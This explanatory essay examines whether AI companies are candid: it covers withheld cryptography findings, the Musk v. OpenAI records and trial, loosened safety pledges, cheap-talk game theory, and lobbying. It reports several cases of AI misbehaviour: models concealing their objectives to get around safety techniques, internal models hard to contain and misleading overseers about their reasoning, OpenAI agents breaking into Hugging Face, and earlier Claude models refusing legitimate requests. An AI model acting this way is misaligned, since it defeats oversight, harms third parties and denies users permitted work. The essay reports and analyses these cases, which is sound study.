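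Withholding a method of attack is different from withholding the fact that an attack may be possible. A bank can change its encryption without knowing how to break the old kind, but it has no reason to hurry if nobody tells it about the danger. Anthropic had been more open in July, when it described two other attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One weakened a signature scheme called HAWK, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so attackers had much less to exploit.

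The name of an algorithm is harder to classify, because it would help attackers decide where to look but also help defenders decide what to replace first. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorized a payment. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) points out that the statement doesn't say whether this mathematics is affected, so Bitcoin's owners know that there is a danger but not whether it threatens them. Other laboratories can learn even from the general announcement that a search may succeed, as they could from the rumor that preceded OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

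The companies also said that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". That wording doesn't rule out a later threat, or a threat to particular government systems. On December 2, according to The Rupture Brief, the US National Security Agency had called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, three federal bodies, including that agency, said in a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements, but both can be true if the danger is serious and there is still time to act.

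Outsiders can't check the companies' claim that people have some time. Companies that feared a run on the banks might have said the same thing, although the government knew enough to contradict them. But the companies have brought forward their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving sooner. This suggests that they take the danger seriously, and it fits their claim that people have some time, but it doesn't show how much.

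As with British beef, the reassurance depends on people taking precautions. This time the statement included that condition, and at least some of the coverage repeated it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) put the reassurance in its headline, but said directly below that the companies still recommended a faster switch.

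The risk of attack is a weaker justification for withholding the dates. Exact dates might show adversaries how quickly an AI model can find such weaknesses, but they would also show rivals how capable each company's models were at the time, and show the public how long each company waited before telling the government. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but without the dates only they and the officials they told can judge whether they did.

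## What do internal records show about AI companies' stated and real intentions?

Emails and notes that a company's leaders wrote at the time are the closest outsiders can get to observing whether those leaders meant what they said. Many of those now public come from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later started a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit while secretly planning to turn it into a business. OpenAI denies this and calls the suit harassment meant to help xAI.

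Internal records can help show whether a broken pledge was a lie from the start, a sincere plan that later changed, or a promise the company could never have kept because of competition.

### Openness and recruitment

OpenAI's founders said at its launch that it would seek to open-source its technology, meaning that anyone could use it. In private they were more guarded. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message from six months earlier, in June 2015, in which Altman told Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation" about what to release.

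On January 2, 2016, Musk forwarded his co-founders an email warning that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, summarized the argument in his reply. If AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

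TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concludes that openness was "mostly a recruiting tactic". In other emails, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was "to attract top talent", and Brockman wanted its message to appeal to the researchers OpenAI hoped to hire. Google and Facebook could pay those researchers far more, so OpenAI needed other ways to attract them.

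But a true statement can also help with hiring, and OpenAI did intend to share its research at first. In March 2016 a fact checker for *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term but might not be later, for example if a technology was dangerous. This was more candid than a simple yes, but it left out the recruiting motive and presented becoming less open as a possibility, although Sutskever had called it the sensible course. The emails therefore show some lack of candor about openness, but not a lie.

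OpenAI released Sutskever's email in March 2024 to show that Musk had agreed with it. In the main text of its post, OpenAI (2024) ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment.

The founders also discussed how well funded OpenAI should appear. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment. "This is real," he wrote, and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk chose the $1 billion figure at least partly to make OpenAI look strong. He may still have meant the promise when he made it, since he stopped giving only after the founders had begun to quarrel.

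### Brockman's notes

By early 2017 OpenAI's founders had realized that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. According to notes of a September 2017 call, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk said they had to work out how to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that was a "B-corp or C-corp or something". A B-corp is a for-profit company with a public mission, and a C-corp is an ordinary American company. Musk wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form". OpenAI says the talks about a new structure failed because he demanded full control.

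On September 20 Musk told the others either to leave and do something on their own or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would give no more money until they firmly committed to staying. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who worked for Musk.

Brockman was writing something different in his personal files, which OpenAI later had to hand over in the lawsuit. In September he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On November 6, after talking with Sutskever, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp". He went on:

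- "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit"
- "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie"

He also wrote that he couldn't see them converting OpenAI to a for-profit without "a very nasty fight". He expected Musk to say that they "weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit without him, and he thought Musk would be right. After a meeting with Musk, he added that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "maybe we should flip to a for profit".

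In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had to decide whether Musk's claims should go to trial. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she concluded that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". California law treats a promise as implying an intention to keep it, so someone who promises without that intention may commit fraud. Marsili's account of lying promises is similar, but it also includes promises that the speaker means to keep but expects to break.

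The judge did not find that Brockman had lied. At that stage she had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to Musk and decide only whether there was a genuine dispute for a trial to settle.

### The fuller version

OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted the notes selectively and that "no one ever lied to Elon". In the longer extract it published, Brockman next writes what they should tell Musk instead, which is that "right now we have these concerns" and that they want to see how fundraising goes. OpenAI also says that "committed" referred to specific terms Musk wanted, which were two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff. Brockman and Sutskever thought it would be deceptive to accept these terms and then create a for-profit without his approval, so they never accepted.

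This context makes the most notorious line much less damaging. The writer says he can't make a statement because it would turn out to be a lie, so he appears to be deciding not to lie.

It helps less with the line about Musk's story, where Brockman seems to concede that they had not been honest with Musk about wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever's preference for a B-corp "was not a secret" and that they had shared it with Musk and his staff. But that doesn't show that Musk knew they still hoped to do it without him, and OpenAI acknowledges that it "privately considered" removing him from the board.

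According to Brockman's notes, they told Musk that they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit and raise money there. This was apparently true, because they spent the next few months doing so. If Musk didn't know the rest, their answer was also deceptive by Sobel's definition, because a fuller one would have left him closer to the truth.

The evidence about Altman is weaker. In the November notes, he tells the other two that if they won't be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp", and says he would prefer to keep Musk involved. He appears willing to accept either structure. He may have exaggerated his enthusiasm in September, but these notes don't show that he believed what he said was false.

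OpenAI says in its defense that by late 2017 it was clear it would need some long-term solution other than remaining solely a nonprofit. On Marsili's account, anyone who believed that and still promised to keep OpenAI solely a nonprofit for good would have been lying. Xu (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, reports Brockman's testimony that he never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. In January 2018, however, he told Musk that they would try their best to remain one. A person can sincerely promise to try while expecting to fail, but can still mislead by keeping quiet about that expectation.

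The records don't support Musk's account of his own intentions very well either. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he presented himself in court as a champion of AI safety, while OpenAI argued that he was happy with a for-profit when he thought he could control it. His lawyers quoted "philanthropic endeavor" from the September call but left out the "B-corp or C-corp" that followed. In November 2015 he had already written that an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. But being willing to convert OpenAI under his own control doesn't mean he agreed to let the others convert it without him.

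### What candor might have cost

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in all. In 2017 he stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million, and after leaving the board in February 2018 he paid just under $10 million more, for office space. These remaining payments were small compared with the billions OpenAI needed.

The founders had other reasons to be careful. OpenAI says Musk might have resumed funding if they accepted his terms, or might have left to build a competitor at Tesla. Brockman worried about the competitor and the fight. The founders also valued the nonprofit's good name. Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool", and on the September call Musk had said it was "absolutely vital" not to lose it. Admitting that they might abandon the nonprofit could have weakened that advantage before they had decided to do so.

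If they did conceal a plan, it wasn't for long. Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for a for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither. OpenAI then announced the subsidiary and said that investors' and employees' returns would be capped.

Musk argues that these disclosures left out the important parts. The draft announcement said investors understood they should never expect a profit. But the cap on returns was above $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only after the subsidiary reached that cap. OpenAI also moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the subsidiary. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or the extent of the transfer.

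Four months after the announcement, Microsoft invested $1 billion in return for rights to as much as $20 billion of profit. OpenAI may have been sincere in warning investors to expect nothing, since it could easily have failed. But a donor who heard only that warning would have had little idea how much investors could make if it succeeded.

In March 2018, after seeing Altman's plans for a commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, asked colleagues whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". He was guessing, but his question shows that at least one well-placed outsider saw the plans as a departure from what donors had paid for.

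The documents suggest that the founders probably meant what they said in 2015 and changed their plan when they saw how much AI would cost. Their conduct from September 2017 to early 2018 is the hardest to defend, because they were reassuring Musk about the nonprofit while at least two of them preferred something else.

### A verdict about the calendar

The trial could have settled whether anyone lied to Musk, but he dropped his fraud claims just before it began. He said he wanted to "streamline" the case, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). Only two of his original 26 claims remained. One was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by misusing money he gave for a particular charitable purpose, and the other was that it had unjustly enriched itself. Gonzalez Rogers had called the existence of such a trust "a toss-up"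 in an earlier ruling, quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

The jury still heard about the notes. Brockman testified that they expressed frustration rather than a concrete plan, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). OpenAI argued that no one had ever promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he couldn't control it.

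On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

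The verdict is not evidence for or against the claim that OpenAI deceived Musk, because he could have been misled in 2017 and still have learned enough to sue well before 2024.

### Misleading colleagues

The trial also produced allegations that Altman had misled people inside OpenAI. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the legal department had cleared a new AI model to skip review by an internal safety board. When lawyers asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

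Sutskever confirmed in court that he wrote a 2023 memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but he returned within days. Altman rejected the portrayal when he testified, and has called himself an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

Murati and Sutskever gave evidence under oath and had worked closely with Altman, so their accounts deserve weight. But they had also fallen out with Altman or left the company, and Murati now runs another AI company. Even if Altman's statement about the safety board was false, it was a lie only if he knew that. The allegation matters because a company can keep a promise to review its models only if the people responsible know when a review is required. If its own chief technology officer can be misled about this,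 the public has little chance of noticing.

### A pledge that depends on being ahead

In 2026, Anthropic publicly narrowed the conditions under which it had pledged to delay developing or releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the revised policy, which says Anthropic will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

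The new condition follows the logic of Emery and colleagues' race, where a company far ahead can be safe without losing its lead, but one with a close rival is tempted to neglect safety. It also makes the pledge easier to give honestly, because even leaders who expect a rival to catch up can sincerely promise to pause while they are ahead.

But the revised pledge is weakest when the race is close, which is when the models predict the most danger. It is also hard to enforce, because whether its condition applies depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead, and outsiders can't see that belief or most of the evidence for it.

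Without private notes like Brockman's, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's leaders already doubted the earlier pledge when they made it. But Anthropic published the change, so regulators and customers can at least stop relying on a plan it has dropped.

Competition is the obvious explanation for such changes, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has warned that pressure to outpace rivals can lead to reckless decisions. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, doesn't accept competition as an excuse. He told Axios that the companies had stalled regulation for years and that the race is "their fault". He argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. A law that bound all the companies might have let them keep promises that were too hard for any one of them to keep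 alone.

Tegmark also says that all the companies "succumb to the incentives", and calls Anthropic the most striking case because it talked so much about safety. Around the same time, however, Anthropic kept to a different limit, refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The US Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and labeling the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, while saying it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns.

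Anthropic's refusal didn't keep AI out of the military, but it may have won customers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. A company can weaken one commitment and keep another, so one broken pledge is weak evidence about whether it meant the others.

### Why the exposed cases are a biased sample

The public knows so much about OpenAI's early plans because Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, sued the company and obtained its internal records. That doesn't mean OpenAI is less honest than Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. Musk also chose which passages to show the court, and he had no reason to include any in which the founders resolved to be truthful.

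The internal records that become public can make dishonesty look more common than it is. Suppose companies make 100 pledges, 20 of them insincere. Suppose revealing documents come out in 30% of the insincere cases, because someone feels cheated and sues, but in only 5% of the sincere ones. The public then sees documents about six insincere pledges and four sincere ones, and might conclude that 60% of companies' pledges are insincere, when the true figure is 20%.

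The same example contains 14 insincere pledges that are never exposed. Leaders who write nothing down, or who stay on good terms with everyone they mislead, leave little for a court to find. Brockman's notes may make candid records rarer, since any executive who followed the trial has learned that a diary can hurt its author.

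## Do companies understate the danger or overstate it?

Private notes like Brockman's rarely become public, so outsiders mostly judge an AI company's view of the danger from its public statements. Some critics say companies play down the danger in these statements to reassure investors and avoid regulation. Others say companies exaggerate it to advertise how powerful their products are, or to obtain rules that hold back competitors.

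### Too calm or too alarming

Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He alleged that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes two Anthropic researchers who agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Samuel Marks said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of cutting corners on safety.

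David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, thinks the alarm about AI is a political ploy. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Coxon had already written that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

In late November Dario Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, independent audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms shape the rules to suit themselves. His reason was that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). A $10 million audit, for example, would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million a year, but only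 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion.

According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should exempt smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. That exemption would protect the start-up in this example, but not a company just large enough to challenge the leaders. It could also leave a real danger unregulated, since safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

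Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, thinks the companies want less regulation. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), he argues that AI executives distract politicians from documented harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, by talking about the end of civilisation. Tobacco companies, by contrast, used to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them observed it.

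Amodei says he began working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), so his concern can't have started as a response to the AI Act, though he could still be exaggerating it now. Large companies' annual reports don't fit Kayser-Bril's account well either. Saeri and colleagues found that developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination far more often than misalignment.

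### Speaking to investors and regulators at once

A company that wanted to look powerful to investors and harmless to regulators would have a reason both to overstate the danger and to understate it. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show how speaking to both audiences at once can make such a company more or less honest than speaking to each separately.

In their model, a speaker knows which of two facts is true, and two listeners each choose between two actions. Suppose a company's new model is either powerful or ordinary. Investors want to put in money only if it is powerful. Regulators want to keep the rules light only if it is ordinary, because they expect a powerful model to be dangerous. The company always wants both the money and the light rules, which are worth this much to it:

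| | Model is powerful | Model is ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| **Investors put in money** | 5 | 2 |
| **Regulators keep rules light** | 3 | 3 |

In separate private meetings, the company would always say "powerful" to investors and "ordinary" to regulators, so neither group would learn anything.

In public, the company has to make the same claim to investors and regulators. If its model is powerful, the company gains 5 from investors by saying so, but would gain only 3 from regulators by calling the model ordinary. If the model is ordinary, the company gains 3 by saying so, but would gain only 2 by calling it powerful. The company does best by telling the truth in both cases, so both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*.

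The company's announcement is informative only because the company values investors' money more than light rules when its model is powerful, and less when its model is ordinary. Suppose the company is about to sell shares, and investors' money is worth 4 to it even when its model is ordinary. It will then say "powerful" whether or not that is true, so nobody will learn anything from the announcement.

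A second audience can also stop a company from telling the truth. Suppose the model is either dangerous or safe, and the company and its regulator both fear an accident. In either case, the company gains 2 if the regulator chooses the right precautions, so in private it tells the regulator the truth. But investors would sell if they believed the model was dangerous, which would cost the company 5. In public, a company with a dangerous model would lose more than it gained by admitting the danger, so it says the model is safe. Companies with safe models say the same, so the regulator learns nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion*.

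If the investors' reaction lowered the company's payoff by only 1, the company would admit the danger in public. Its wish to inform the regulator would also keep it honest with investors, an effect called *one-sided discipline*, so they could believe public statements about the danger that they could never have believed in private.

When there are only two possibilities, such as a model being safe or dangerous, a company that would be honest with each audience in private will also be honest in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, considers three possible types of speaker and finds cases where private talk is informative but no public statement is credible. A regulator who wants to know whether a model is safe, risky or catastrophic may therefore learn more from a private conversation than from a public statement.

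Even when the company could make a credible public statement, it may prefer to stay vague. In the first example, suppose both audiences think "powerful" and "ordinary" are equally likely. Investors mostly fear missing a winner, and regulators mostly fear burdening a harmless product. If the company stays vague, investors therefore put in money and regulators keep the rules light. The company then gets 8 if its model is powerful and 5 if it is ordinary, compared with 5 and 3 if it tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons give the similar example of a boss who won't say which of two employees will be promoted, because both will stay as long as neither knows.

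In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested games of this kind in a laboratory. They found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes communication between the speaker and the first audience. Speakers also conveyed more information in games where theory predicts that honest talk is possible.

### What Anthropic told investors

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public while assuring governments that their models were safe enough. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) predicted that their statements would "vacillate between optimistic and cautious". That week OpenAI warned that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Anthropic, which was closer to going public, announced that safeguards in its updated models would interrupt users less often. The contrast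 fits the two-audience model, but Anthropic may also have been responding to customers' complaints that its earlier models refused legitimate requests.

The length of the risk section in a company's prospectus is a poor measure of how much danger the company admits. Anthropic's prospectus for potential shareholders, published on October 26, devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX's had devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But the risk section of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, was 50,400 words long.

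In its S-1, Anthropic gave investors the more unusual warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

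Despite these warnings, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, accuses Anthropic of playing the danger down "quite a lot". He says it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as routine, and understates its own willingness to pay for safety so that it will sound like a normal company.

A statement that AI "could" destroy humanity is true whether the chance is one in a million or one in four. But Anthropic would have trouble hiding the higher figure, because Amodei and Hubinger had both given estimates in public. The State of AI pointed out before the filing that a prospectus that understated the risk would contradict Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. A company can also face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus.

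### Public concern and survey answers

Ideally, researchers would test whether organizations exaggerate or understate their concern by comparing what each one says in public with what it believes. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) comes close to this, using a consultation that the European Commission held in 2020 and 2021 on its planned AI law. Of 857 submissions, 348 included both a written statement and survey answers. In the survey, respondents rated their concern about safety and rights, and the importance of making AI systems explainable.

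A language model scored the written statements on the same three subjects. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina put both sets of scores on a common scale and subtracted each respondent's survey score from its text score. Business associations had the largest positive gap (+1.00), meaning they expressed relatively more concern in their statements than in the survey. Public authorities had a gap of −0.70. The average gaps for academics, charities and campaign groups, citizens, and trade unions were also negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

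This gap is weak evidence that businesses exaggerate, because the text scores for safety had almost no correlation with the survey answers (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). The model gave nearly identical scores each time it read the same statement, so random scoring errors don't explain the mismatch. It may have been measuring something else, since it was instructed to score whether a text talked about safety risks, while survey respondents reported how worried they were. Someone can write three pages about a risk because a law deals with it, without being very worried. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina therefore warn against treating the gap as a direct measure of strategic intent.

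Both measures are also centered on the average respondent, so a positive gap means that business associations expressed more concern, relative to other respondents, in their statements than in their survey answers. If every respondent had exaggerated equally in writing, the average gap would still have been zero. The survey was part of the same consultation as the statements, so a respondent who wanted to mislead the Commission could have misrepresented its views in both. The sample included only 38 business associations, which answered before the release of ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about the leading AI companies today.

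### Testimony and lobbying

A company's requests about a particular bill can reveal more about its views than its general warnings do. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing and testing the most capable AI models. The next month, Time magazine published documents in which OpenAI had asked European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the aim of the law. The two positions seem inconsistent, but OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4 between the 2022 request and the Senate testimony, so Altman may have changed his mind.

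Amodei also asked the Senate for mandatory testing in 2023. A year later, Anthropic asked California legislators to amend a bill, SB 1047, so that the state would have less power to penalize developers before a catastrophe had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks.

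In both cases, a company that had warned or would soon warn about AI wanted a specific rule to be weaker. That fits better with the accusation that companies resist regulation than with the accusation that they invent dangers to obtain it. But the companies may also have sincerely believed that the rules were badly designed. The leading companies don't always want the same rules. In April 2026, Fortune described Illinois as the "latest battleground" between OpenAI and Anthropic, over liability for catastrophes caused by AI.

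### What employees believe

The Axios report of November 24 is evidence against the idea that companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products. If they did, we might expect their employees to be calmer in private than their executives are in public. But sources told Mills that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. They said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had given their overseers misleading accounts of their reasoning. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

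Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. VandeHei and Allen write that Amodei later confirmed part of the report by disclosing that Anthropic had delayed its releases.

These sources were anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. "Many" could also mean a small share of the staff. But the concern predates the companies' share sales. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found significant worry among AI workers two and a half years earlier.

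The employees disagree about how worried their leaders are. Marks said that concern rises with seniority, and Coxon said that executives are more afraid than they admit, which would mean that some are misleading the public. But several of Mills's sources said that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, in which case the executives may sincerely believe their more reassuring statements.

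### When a leader's estimate changes

Altman's public position changed a good deal in 2026. In April he accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over its Mythos model and, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, asked the public to tone down the debate about AI. By August he was slowing the release of Astra because OpenAI couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks. On November 30 he and Greg Brockman warned that even a well-aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

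He had new evidence by then. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But OpenAI also had a powerful new model to promote and a share sale to prepare, so his incentives had changed too.

Anthropic's tone changed even faster. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Four weeks later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The statements are compatible, because the first was about Anthropic's current models and the second was about the pace of future progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind over the preceding months, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer. He also acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic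 of hype and regulatory capture.

An estimate of the risk can change even if the speaker learns nothing new about the technology. Amodei rejects a fixed probability of disaster from AI because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% if companies are careful and 40% if they race. If the executive thinks companies have a 75% chance of being careful, the overall estimate is about 14%. If that chance falls to 25%, the estimate rises to about 31%.

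An executive with these beliefs could tell investors that the risk is 5% "with the right precautions" and tell legislators that it is 31%. Neither would be a lie, but each could deceive, because the executive would have chosen the figure to suit the audience and left out the other. To compare two estimates, we need to know what each speaker assumed about everyone else's behavior.

### Telling strategy from sincere belief

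The easiest way to test Coxon's allegation would be to compare what the same executives said in private and in public about the same question in the same week. A large difference that always favored the company would be good evidence of strategic misstatement. If an executive had sincerely changed their mind, internal forecasts should have changed too, and every audience should have heard the new view. If the public estimate of the danger fell before a share sale and rose before a vote on regulation while internal forecasts stayed the same, that would look much more like strategy.

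Sincere disagreement tends to rest on a specific belief that both sides can name. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks Amodei underestimates how long it will take to make very advanced AI safe. Amodei appears to think that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, while Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that making it very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China. They could disagree about this even if neither side had anything to gain from its position. A company can therefore sound alarmist to Sacks and complacent to Lifland without misstating its beliefs to either.

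Timing alone is weak evidence that a company is exaggerating the danger, because AI companies update their products so often that some warnings are bound to coincide with an update. When an essay by Amodei about AI's dangers appeared on the same day as an update to Claude, Quartz called the timing "marketing-grade" but allowed that his argument might be sincere. Karpf (2026) makes a more substantial point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race. A slowdown could preserve its lead, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

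If a company doesn't stop building AI on its own, that doesn't show its warnings are false. Sacks proposed judging the companies by their actions, arguing that they don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). But a company in a prisoner's dilemma races even if it would prefer that everyone be careful. Marks gave this explanation for why companies keep building, citing commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026).

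Smaller sacrifices are more informative. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which slowed its own work without restricting its rivals. A company that only wanted publicity would be less likely to do this, although it might accept a six-week delay to gain a good reputation before new laws are written. Anthropic's support for a rule would be better evidence if the rule hurt it more than its competitors, for example by applying only to the company with the most capable model.

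## What happens when everyone softens what they say?

If one executive softens a warning, the audience can still hear the full version from someone else, but if everyone who knows about the danger softens their warnings, nobody corrects the false impression. The speakers may also mislead one another, since each hears only what the others are willing to say in public.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI start-up Conjecture, thought this was already happening. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they describe people who privately believed that progress toward AGI should stop, but who kept quiet about it and argued for milder measures. These people considered a stop politically impossible and feared they would lose influence if they called for one.

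The main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's rules about which safeguards it needs before it develops more capable models. According to Leahy and Alfour, many safety researchers endorsed these policies much more loudly than they admitted wanting a stop. Leahy and Alfour then kept hearing that their view was in the minority. They also allege, without naming anyone, that many AI company leaders privately favored a stop but wouldn't say so because it would hurt them in the race.

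Leahy and Alfour call this lying. In Sobel's terms it would be deception without a lie, since the speakers avoid saying anything they believe to be false. Leahy and Alfour's argument about coordination doesn't depend on which term is used. Anyone who keeps quiet makes the people who speak look more extreme, which makes it harder to speak. Each person then blames their silence on the Overton window, the limits of acceptable opinion, although that silence helps to set those limits.

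### When a milder proposal is honest

A commenter on the post objected that people can honestly campaign for their second choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. This is dishonest only if they elsewhere misrepresent their preference for $20.

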